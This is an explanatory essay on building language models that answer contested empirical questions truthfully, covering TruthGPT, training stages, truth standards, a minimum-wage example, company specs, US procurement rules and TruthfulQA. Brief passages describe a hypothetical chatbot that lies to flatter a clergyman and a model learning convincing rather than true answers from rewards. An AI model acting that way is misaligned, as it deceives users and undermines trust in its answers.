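# Can a language model be built to tell the truth on contested questions?

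## The TruthGPT proposal and how a chatbot gets its views

In early 2023, Elon Musk proposed a chatbot called TruthGPT as a rival to ChatGPT. Such chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to continue any passage with plausible words. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He accused it of training its model to be politically correct at the expense of the truth, and promised a model that would seek the truth instead. His company eventually released its chatbot as Grok. The promise raises the question of how a developer could build a language model that is right on contested empirical questions, meaning questions about how the world is on which informed people or large groups disagree.

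### What Musk proposed

Complaints that ChatGPT was "woke" began within weeks of its release on 30 November 2022. On 16 December Musk tweeted that training AI to be "woke – in other words, lie – is deadly" (Prakash, 2023, *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company*). ChatGPT's refusals added to the complaints. In February users found that it would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump (Fortune, 2023). When Alex Epstein, an advocate of fossil fuels, posted a screenshot of ChatGPT refusing to favor them, Musk replied that there was "great danger in training an AI to lie", according to The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*. On 17 February he tweeted "What we need is TruthGPT" (Silicon Republic), and on 9 March he registered a company, X.AI.

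He explained the idea at more length in an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that aired on 17 April. Political correctness, he said, is "simply another way of saying untruthful things". TheWrap's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He’ll Launch ChatGPT Rival* also quotes his description of the alternative, a "maximum truth seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", which is more a goal than a design. Igor Babuschkin, the researcher Musk had reportedly picked to lead the work, had described the aim more modestly in February, as improving reasoning and "factualness".

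Musk also thought such an AI would be safer. He argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. In July 2023 he added that the usual alternative, programming morality into the AI, raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that a model given a good character could easily turn into its opposite, an idea known as the Waluigi effect after a villain in the Super Mario games.

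The blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes the July remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), liked the spirit of this but thought it would fail. He noted that scientists find fruit flies interesting, but their interest rarely benefits the flies. Similarly, an AI that found humans interesting might keep them in tanks, or learn what it wanted and turn to something else. Alexander saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect, and argued that if it were real, it would apply to a truth-seeking AI too.

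His other objection, which matters more for the engineering, is that many different goals fit the same rewards. Developers shape a model by rewarding some behavior and punishing other behavior. An AI rewarded for acts that look curious may explore jungles and icy moons as its makers hoped, but have acquired a drive to know the position of every atom in the solar system. That drive would be easiest to satisfy if the solar system were empty. On a smaller scale, a developer who rewards answers that look true to a judge may get a model that is good at giving convincing answers, whether or not they are true.

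### What is right in the complaint

A good part of the complaint about ChatGPT holds up even if the safety argument fails. OpenAI conceded some of it the day before Musk's TruthGPT tweet, in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The company explained that human reviewers rate the model's possible answers under its guidelines, one of which was to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". It agreed that many complaints about biased answers were valid and that ChatGPT sometimes refused requests it should have met. It had instructed reviewers not to favor any political group, and it called any bias that emerged anyway a bug.

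Even people who think Musk's plan could end in catastrophe agree that it responds to a real problem. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that companies' efforts to keep their models from offending users make the models evasive and may bias some answers.

Trying to avoid offense can make a model less accurate. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of someone who asks for an athletic game at which men and women would do equally well on average. To design one, a model has to name the relevant physical differences between the sexes. A model that its makers have pushed too far toward acceptability may refuse or get the differences wrong, and the person then misses out on a useful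 answer that would also have served equality.

The strongest form of Musk's case is that companies and their raters shape answers, and that where the accurate answer is awkward, some of this shaping will favor the acceptable one. But a "politically correct" answer is not necessarily untruthful. A refusal to write a poem, for example, contains no false statement. The Trump and Biden poems show uneven treatment, which is a different fault. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, made roughly this objection in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'* (Zahn, 2023). He said Musk was right that unreliable models are a danger, but that anyone who wants to be credible about truth has to keep it separate from politics. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni suspected that by "truth" Musk meant "agrees with me".

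In *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True*, Bailey and Schneider (2023) object to building a truth-telling chatbot at all. They argue that a search engine gives users a list of sites to weigh, while a chatbot gives them a few finished paragraphs without explaining how it arrived at them, so a chatbot with a reputation for truth would weaken people's own judgment. This worry is fair, but it applies to every chatbot people already use, and it is a better reason to show the evidence than to care less about accuracy.

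### Four places where a developer can set a view

A chatbot's stated view on a subject can come from its pretraining, its fine-tuning, the feedback it receives or its system prompt. The question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" can be followed through all four. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put this and 549 other questions to models at many points in their training. They had GPT-4o sort each answer into support, neutral or oppose. For this question, "support" means that the answer favors immigration. The question is mostly about values, but people who argue over it also rely on answers to contested empirical questions, such as whether immigration lowers the wages of native workers. A model's answers to those can come from the same four sources.

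In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, much of it from the internet. In OpenAI's example, it might learn to complete "instead of turning left, she turned ___". After billions of sentences, it has picked up grammar, many facts, some ability to reason and some of the writers' biases. The result, called a base model, is not yet a chatbot. Given the immigration question, it may continue with a politician's speech or more questions from the same survey instead of answering. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to get base models to answer.

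A political tilt already appears in the pretraining text of OLMo 3, a model whose makers publish their data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled that text for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* About 94% of the sampled documents had no clear political leaning, and among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1. The researchers then asked the model to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in many wordings. The base model answered erratically, but it leaned the same way as the finished chatbot, which opposed restrictive migration policy. The researchers stress that these correlations, across eight policy issues, do not establish that changing the text would change the model.

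**Fine-tuning.** Next the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of example requests and good replies, so that it begins to behave like an assistant. The choice of examples strongly affects the views it expresses. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 base model on two popular collections. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the increase came in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points.

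Nobody compiled either collection to teach a view on immigration. The researchers think the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give cautious non-answers. If so, another company's model learned OpenAI's policy on controversial topics from saved chats.

**Feedback.** In the third stage, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters who follow a rule against taking positions will prefer a survey of the arguments on immigration to a yes-or-no answer, so the chatbot will gradually come to give surveys more often.

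How far the model's stance drifts depends on the pairs of answers used for feedback. Bhatia and colleagues found that in a standard collection, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance, so comparing them provides little information about stance. The classic method moved support for immigration by 11 points, and one newer method moved it by 18, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had. The researchers describe such changes as minimal, which seems a little strong given the 18-point shift. When they deliberately built pairs that differed in stance, feedback could reshape the model's position.

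Last, whoever operates the chatbot can write a **system prompt**, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question in every conversation. The prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, so a debating site could tell its chatbot to argue for closed borders and get the old answers back by deleting the line. OpenAI trains its models to give priority to the company's own rules, then to instructions from the business running the service, then to the user's. A system prompt is quick and easy to change, but its effects can be hard to foresee, as xAI found when an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims preceded a run of antisemitic answers from Grok.

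Companies now write down what this shaping should achieve. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public document on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI uses it as a target for training and says in it that its released models do not yet fully match the document.

### Truthful, honest, truth-seeking, calibrated, neutral

Musk's phrase runs together several properties that a model can have separately. Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues drew the basic distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021). A truthful system makes only true statements, and an honest one states only what it believes. They add a third term, undeluded, for a system whose beliefs are all true. For any statement *S*:

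- Truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

A system is truthful if it is honest and free from delusion. Both are needed because an honest system can still state falsehoods that it believes. A system that believes nothing and says nothing is also honest, free from delusion and truthful, so developers have to require usefulness as well. In practice, "truthful" means that a system rarely states falsehoods.

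Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard because nobody can yet reliably establish what a given model believes, and a developer could evade an honesty rule by building a model too opaque to examine. But a truthfulness standard requires somebody to judge what is false. They therefore aim to prevent "negligent" falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have known it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, adopted this standard in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* and suggested aiming for 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims to be free of negligent falsehood. He also admitted that the criteria, including those for controversial questions, were not yet precise enough to train on.

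*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* uses a story to show how truth-seeking also differs from honesty. In 1543, just after Copernicus publishes his claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, someone asks "LatGPT", a chatbot trained on large amounts of church text, whether he is right. A dishonest LatGPT reasons that he probably is, but notices that the user is a clergyman who will be angry, and replies that heliocentrism is false. An honest LatGPT that does not seek the truth concludes and says that the theory is false because it contradicts the Pope. A truth-seeking LatGPT also starts from the church's position but judges astronomical observations a better guide than the Pope. It replies that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations.

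The dishonest model and the sincerely mistaken one give identical replies, so nobody could tell them apart by the reply alone, and a rater who shared the church's view would mark both as correct. More honesty would fix only the dishonest model. The mistaken one needs the ability to revise its beliefs from training by reasoning, which the post calls truth-seeking. The post concedes that this definition is incomplete, because a model should not overturn its beliefs on every occasion, and allowing only changes that lead toward the truth brings back the question of what counts as true. *Martingale Score* (2025) likewise treats truth-seeking as a process of weighing evidence, and warns that it may not reduce to a single number for a developer to maximize.

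A calibrated model's claims at 70% confidence turn out true about 70% of the time. LatGPT could have given Copernicus a 40% chance of being right and been well calibrated, but only a long run of such estimates would show it. A model can also be well calibrated but uninformative. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are yes, a model that gives every question a 50% chance of yes is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone tell which answers are yes.

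A politically neutral model treats opposing camps alike, so it writes both poems or neither. Because neutrality depends only on equal treatment, a model can be neutral without regard to the facts, and where the evidence favors one side, neutrality conflicts with truthfulness. A strictly neutral LatGPT would have given Copernicus and the Pope equal space. Ceron and colleagues consider full neutrality impossible anyway, since giving every opinion equal room would mean including defenses of Nazism.

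Not all companies use these words the same way. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists truthfulness and calibration as parts of honesty.

### The order of the work

A developer who wants a truth-seeking model starts by choosing a truth standard, the rule for deciding which answers count as correct. In 1543, for example, the developer would have had to choose between the Pope and the astronomers' tables. Training and testing both depend on this choice. The developer then prepares the pretraining text, fine-tunes the model on chosen examples, decides which answers to reward and who or what will judge them, and writes the system prompt. Finally, the developer tests whether the model is right about contested questions it wasn't trained to answer.

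## Deciding what will count as true

Even if every contested empirical question has one objectively right answer, a developer cannot train a model on that answer until somebody has written it down. Fine-tuning requires example replies, and rewarding accuracy requires a person or program to mark replies as right or wrong. Engineers call these marks "labels" and the answers they treat as correct "ground truth". The second term slightly overstates how certain those answers are. For a program that reads X-rays, for example, the ground truth is usually what some radiologists wrote about the images.

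OpenAI met this problem with ChatGPT. It said the model's plausible but wrong answers were hard to fix, partly because "currently there's no source of truth" to train it against. A truth standard provides one. If the developer doesn't choose a standard, each person who labels answers will apply their own.

### How OpenAI mixed several standards in InstructGPT

In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argue that something like this happened with InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. They start from four classical theories of truth. On the consensus theory, a claim is true if everyone agrees on it; on the correspondence theory, if it matches reality; on the coherence theory, if it fits into a wider system of truths; and on the pragmatic theory, if it is useful. The researchers find traces of all four in InstructGPT's training.

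Pretraining favors consensus, because a model tends to repeat whatever its training text repeats. It also favors coherence. Given the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, InstructGPT assigned a probability of 99.12% to "mortal" as the conclusion. After pretraining, 40 English-speaking workers judged the model's answers. OpenAI had told them to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and helpfulness is a pragmatic test. But the workers also knew that objects fall downward and that unicorns are fantasy, so they were comparing answers with reality too.

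A small experiment shows that two of these standards can conflict. The researchers had several sizes of GPT-3 and InstructGPT complete the phrase "Two plus two equals" 100 times each. Larger models were more likely to get it wrong, in up to a quarter of the runs. The researchers trace the error to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the Party can make people believe that the answer is five. "Five" is therefore sometimes a correct guess about how an English text continues, even though it is always wrong as arithmetic. Training on feedback from human raters, who wanted correct arithmetic, removed the error in all but one model.

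Munn and colleagues conclude that AI developers construct truth, and they call the hope for a single source of truth naive. They still want to test claims against reality, however imperfectly people understand it. Their account of the training is convincing, but the conflict between the theories is smaller than they suggest. Correspondence is a view about what truth is, so someone who thinks that true claims match reality can still use a poll of experts as evidence of which claims are true.

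InstructGPT's main problem was more practical, in that OpenAI used different priorities to train and evaluate it. In its paper on the model, OpenAI reports that labelers put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

### Five standards and where they fail

The obvious choice is expert consensus, which means the model should state what most specialists in the field believe. Specialists know the evidence and criticize one another's work, and a developer can find their view in review articles and surveys. But they have also been badly wrong. For nearly half a century, health advisers told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. In a 2005 review, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues found that evidence available from 1970 already showed this was likely to be harmful. They estimated that a systematic review at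 that time might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in Britain and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. Gastroenterologists, too, were wrong to blame most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, as Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s when they found that a bacterium was the main cause.

The usual reply is that consensus is still the best guide for non-experts. People who distrust the consensus have to follow somebody else, and for every dissenter like Marshall, many others were wrong and have been forgotten for that reason. A model that followed the gastroenterologists in 1985 would have been wrong about ulcers but right about most other questions of digestion. However, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that agreement among many experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views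 at least partly independently, since a hundred people who copy one authority add nothing to that authority's word.

This reply seems right about people and mostly right about models, though a model trained on every published trial is not a typical non-expert. It might sometimes identify what the experts have missed, as a careful reader could have done with infant sleep in 1970. But its developer, usually a non-expert, has no easy way to tell such an insight from a mistake.

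A developer can also name trusted sources, such as a health agency, a statistics office or an encyclopedia. This is simple to apply, and outsiders can check whether the developer followed its own list. TruthfulQA, a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, gives a source for each correct answer, often a Wikipedia page. But if a trusted source is wrong, the model will be wrong too. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization tweeted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A model trained on the tweet would have contradicted users who were right, and would have kept doing so until somebody retrained it, even after the organization changed its website.

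Majority judgment, whether of raters, the public or documents on the internet, is cheap to collect and gives nobody special authority. The Marquis de Condorcet made a mathematical case for it in 1785, showing that if many independent judges are each right more than half the time, their majority is right more often than any one of them. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

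Most people can be wrong about a question of fact. In a 2017 survey of 12,000 people in 14 countries, Hans Rosling's Gapminder Foundation asked whether the share of the world's population in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed about the same or almost halved over the previous 20 years. It had almost halved, but only 7% of people chose that answer, far fewer than if they had picked at random. The answer that appears in the most documents can also be wrong. Munn and colleagues cite a test in which a model often answered "America" where the right answer was Namibia, because America appears much more often in text.

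A developer can avoid relying on any of these authorities by scoring the model against later outcomes. If the model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the developer can check the next day whether it rained, and over many such forecasts can see whether the model is calibrated. But this method is slow, and it often can't answer questions about causes. After a government changes a policy, for example, nobody can observe what would have happened without the change.

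The last option is probability given the evidence, meaning that the model should believe each claim to the degree that all the available evidence supports it. In principle this is the best of the five, because the others are mostly shortcuts to it, and it allows an answer of 70% where they push toward yes or no. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, for example, would estimate probabilities of this kind. In practice somebody has to decide what the evidence supports, and competent people differ. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. A developer who had hired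 only one of these teams to label the answer would not have known how much the label depended on the choice of team.

### A worked example: the minimum wage

Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? People who argue about this are often answering different questions.

One question is what a particular rise in the minimum wage did in a particular place. On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighboring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise. They reported in 1994 that average employment rose by about 0.6 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania, a relative gain of about 2.8. David Neumark and William Wascher then collected payroll records from restaurants in the same area and found a relative loss. Card and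 Krueger later analyzed official payroll data and found an effect close to zero. Economists therefore disagreed about the direction of the effect even when they had a clear event and a natural comparison.

Another question is how minimum wages affect employment on average. Economists often measure this with the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage. In a 2024 review of 72 studies, Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer found a median of −0.13. At that value, a minimum wage that raises a group's average pay by 10% reduces its employment by 1.3%, and the group's total earnings still rise by more than 8%.

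Individual estimates vary a lot. In a 2019 study of 138 state-level minimum wage increases, Doruk Cengiz and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.41, which means a gain in jobs, but the standard error was 0.43, so their data also fit a modest loss. Neumark and Peter Shirley, reviewing the American research in 2022, stressed that about 79% of the estimates were negative. Their result is compatible with Dube and Zipperer's, because most estimates can be negative while the typical one is small.

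A third question is what a specific future increase would do. In July 2019 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, examined a proposal to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2025. Its median estimate was a loss of 1.3 million jobs, and it gave a two-thirds chance that the loss would fall between about zero and 3.7 million. The range is wide partly because $15 would have been much higher relative to typical pay in low-wage states than most of the minimums economists had studied.

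The CBO also expected the increase to raise the pay of 17 million workers and lift 1.3 million people out of poverty. Whether that would be worth the lost jobs is a question about values, so two people could accept every number in the forecast and still disagree.

Now suppose a user asks whether the $15 minimum would have cost jobs. The five standards give different answers.

| Truth standard | What the model would answer |
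|---|---|
| Expert consensus | It depends on the year. In a survey of economists published in 1979, 90% agreed, some with reservations, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. In a 2015 University of Chicago poll of leading economists on a $15 minimum, 26% expected substantially lower employment among low-wage workers, 24% did not and 38% were uncertain. |
| Trusted source | With the CBO as the source: probably about 1.3 million jobs, perhaps none. With the review that Dube wrote for the British government in 2019: minimum wages have had a very muted effect on employment so far. |
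| Majority judgment | Whatever most raters happen to think. Polls more often ask whether people favor the increase, and 62% of Americans did in a 2021 Pew survey. |
| Later outcomes | No answer, because Congress never passed the increase. |
| Probability given the evidence | Some loss is more likely than not and would probably be small next to the gain in pay, but a large loss is possible. |

Most of these answers are defensible, and a plain "yes" or "no" label would be wrong or misleading under nearly all of them. The majority standard does worst here because it shifts the question from what would happen to what people want. Later outcomes fail as a test for the kind of question voters ask, even though they look like the most objective one.

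### Sorting questions before answering them

The example suggests that a developer should sort a question before applying any standard to it. A workable rule has three steps:

1. Check whether the answer changes with the meaning of a word. If a café cuts every shift by an hour and fires nobody, it has reduced hours of work but not the number of people employed. Where that matters, the question is **dependent on a definition**, and the model should answer it for each reasonable meaning.
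2. Check whether people who agreed on all the facts would still disagree. If so, what remains is **a matter of values**. The model should give the facts and explain the trade-off, without presenting one side's preference as a finding.
3. For what is left, check whether different kinds of evidence agree so well that one more study would hardly change the answer. If they do, the question is **settled** and the model should answer plainly. If they don't, it is **uncertain**, and the model should give a range or a probability.

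Under this rule, it is settled that modest increases in the minimum wage have not eliminated most low-wage jobs, since even the studies that find job losses don't find losses that large. The effect of the $15 proposal is uncertain. Whether Congress should have passed it is a matter of values.

The rule ignores how loudly people disagree. OpenAI's early guideline was to avoid taking positions on controversial topics. Under a guideline like that, a determined minority can stop the model from answering a settled question by disputing it. Many people believe that vaccines cause autism, but large studies in several countries have found no link, so a truthful model should say that vaccines don't cause it.

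The rule would also have helped with some past expert errors. In 1970, experts advised putting babies to sleep on their fronts, but published evidence already conflicted with this advice, so the rule would have classed infant sleeping position as "uncertain". That would not have been the right answer, but it would have been much better than confidently repeating the advice.

A developer still needs a standard of truth, because somebody has to judge whether the evidence agrees. One with a political aim could call questions settled or uncertain to suit that aim. Expert consensus is a reasonable default, as long as the developer checks it against the studies and, where possible, against outcomes.

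### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's current standard is the version of its Model Spec published on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

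On the minimum wage, a model with these values would admit that the forecast is uncertain and leave the trade-off to the user. The values are less help in deciding how uncertain the model should be. Honesty and calibration make a model truthful about what it knows, but it can have both and still rely on a poor set of sources.

Earlier versions of the Model Spec covered this under the heading "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarized that section in February 2025 as a balance that includes not steering users with an agenda. In August 2026 the company also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). To answer "Why does raising the minimum wage always destroy jobs?" well, for example, a model must first reject the "always".

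Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous one and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious fault in a truth standard, because an example in which the model tells a user that the Earth is round gives it almost no guidance on the minimum wage. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI cut a section telling the model to be curious and treated the cut as a matter of style. This criticism is fair if truth-seeking means being willing to revise one's beliefs.

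Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and less on rules than OpenAI's Model Spec, and Mowshowitz thinks the new version of the Spec has widened that difference. But Anthropic makes a more definite choice than OpenAI about what counts as true. It wants Claude's confidence in a claim to follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. In effect, it chooses probability given the evidence over trusted sources. A model that followed this standard well in March 2020 might have told users that airborne spread of COVID-19 was a real possibility.

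Anthropic also draws a line much like the sorting rule. It asks Claude not to share its own opinions on heated political issues by default, mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The weak point is that Claude itself has to judge when the evidence is clear. If its training has skewed that judgment, it will contradict a health agency that is right while believing that it is following the evidence.

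### The US government's two principles

Governments have begun to write standards too. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

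The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, with a large exception for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. The order therefore lets a company comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could in principle sell the government a slanted model by disclosing the slant, though it would still have to meet the truth-seeking principle.

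Trump's opening example is fair. An AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them, which is a plain factual error. But the order's description of DEI covers two different things: the suppression of facts about race or sex, which any truth standard should forbid, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers run experiments to test whether employers treat identical job applications differently by race, and why. Classing the concepts as ideology partly settles those questions before anyone looks at the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the order's demand for scientific inquiry.

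The guidance for agencies is milder. In December 2025 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". In *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), Axios notes that "woke" appears in the memo only in the title of the order, and that the text reads more like rules for high-risk contracts. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had earlier described the order as mainly aimed at DEI.

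For every purchase of a language model, Vought requires agencies to request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources that help people use the product properly, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Most large AI companies already publish the first three. Agencies may also request a second, more revealing set of items if the planned use calls for it. These include what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, which outputs its filters block, the results of its tests for political bias, and any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government. They also include the system prompt, in particular its instructions for responding when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to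 individual interpretation". Requesting those instructions comes close to requesting the developer's sorting rule, but an agency can buy a model without seeing them.

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts should make the requirements material, so that an agency can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the memo lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

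The Department of Energy turned this into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May. The rules apply where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. For now they exclude the management contracts under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories. Contractors must test for ideological bias on government-approved questions, including, where feasible, pairs of prompts like the requests for Trump and Biden poems. They must fix any systematic bias at their own expense and check every year that the system still complies. If a contractor fails to correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

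These penalties are real, but they depend on rather loose definitions. The department's clause defines a truth-seeking system as one "oriented toward" factual and accurate answers with documented limitations. The contractor warrants that it used processes reasonably designed to promote accuracy, such as curated data and suitable tests. The department's guidance tells contracting officers to set minimum accuracy thresholds case by case, but the clause contains no general threshold and no rule for deciding which answers are accurate.

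The department's neutrality requirement goes further than Trump's order. The order forbids partisan judgments that developers deliberately build in and conceal, while the department's clause requires that, by default, the system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whatever the developer intended. Taken literally, this conflicts with the truth-seeking requirement. The claim that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and an accurate model disfavors it every time someone asks. The clause has no rule for which requirement takes precedence.

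The minimum wage is a harder case with the same gap. A contractor's model might answer that a $15 minimum would probably eliminate some jobs, but few compared with the gain in pay. The contractor could defend that answer as truth-seeking, while a reviewer on either side of the debate could call it biased. Neither Trump's order nor Vought's memo names anyone to settle the dispute on the evidence, so in practice the agency paying for the model would decide.

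## What the training text teaches, and whether it can be rewritten

A developer who has chosen a truth standard could apply it to the text the model learns from. Musk has proposed doing this for all of that text. The idea responds to a weakness of pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true.

### Why a good predictor repeats mistakes

In pretraining, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a certain sentence about broken mirrors ends in "luck" in 70% of the documents where it appears. If the model gives "luck" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

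−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log (1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.7. A perfect predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in its text, and truth matters only insofar as the writers happened to be right.

Writers differ, so a good predictor also uses clues about who is writing. Roughly, its probability for an answer is an average over the kinds of writer who might have produced the passage:

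P(answer | question) = Σ P(writer | question) × P(answer | writer, question)

This average can favor a falsehood that most writers reject. Imagine that 40% of the texts asking what happens when you smash a mirror come from writers on superstition, who nearly all answer "seven years of bad luck". The other 60% know better, but they express it in a dozen ways: the glass breaks, you cut yourself, nothing happens. The superstition is then the likeliest single answer. (Some researchers think that fine-tuning for truthfulness works mainly by selecting one of these learned speakers, or personas.)

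More training doesn't fix this. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) separates two reasons why a model says false things. One is that it hasn't learned something well enough. GPT-3, for example, answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A better predictor would make fewer such errors. The other reason is that the false answer is likely in the training text. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, and a better predictor should produce more of them. In the experiment by Munn and colleagues, large models sometimes answered "five" for two plus two, which looks like an imitative falsehood.

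### TruthfulQA and what became of its main finding

Lin and colleagues measured imitative falsehoods with 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without trying them out.

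Larger models generally did worse. With the standard prompt, the smallest GPT-3 gave true answers to 37% of the questions and the largest to 20%. For the question about the mirror, the smallest model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

The researchers had selected questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong, which explains some of the result but not all of it. On the 380 questions they had not tested on the model beforehand, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.26 for the second largest, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. A separate family of models, which had played no part in the selection, also got worse with size. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions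 was not the problem.

The best result came from a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. With it, the largest GPT-3 answered 58% of questions truthfully, up from 20%, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. But most of the gain came from answers like "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as truthful. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

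The finding about size no longer holds. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that the best scores now often belong to the most capable models, and that even base models seem to improve as they grow. But at a given level of general ability, base models still score well below finished chatbots, which suggests that later training accounts for much of the improvement. It is less clear why base models improved. A stronger base model may be better at recognizing the kind of question that appears in debunking articles. Some models were probably also trained on the test questions, since *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that these questions have leaked into training text.

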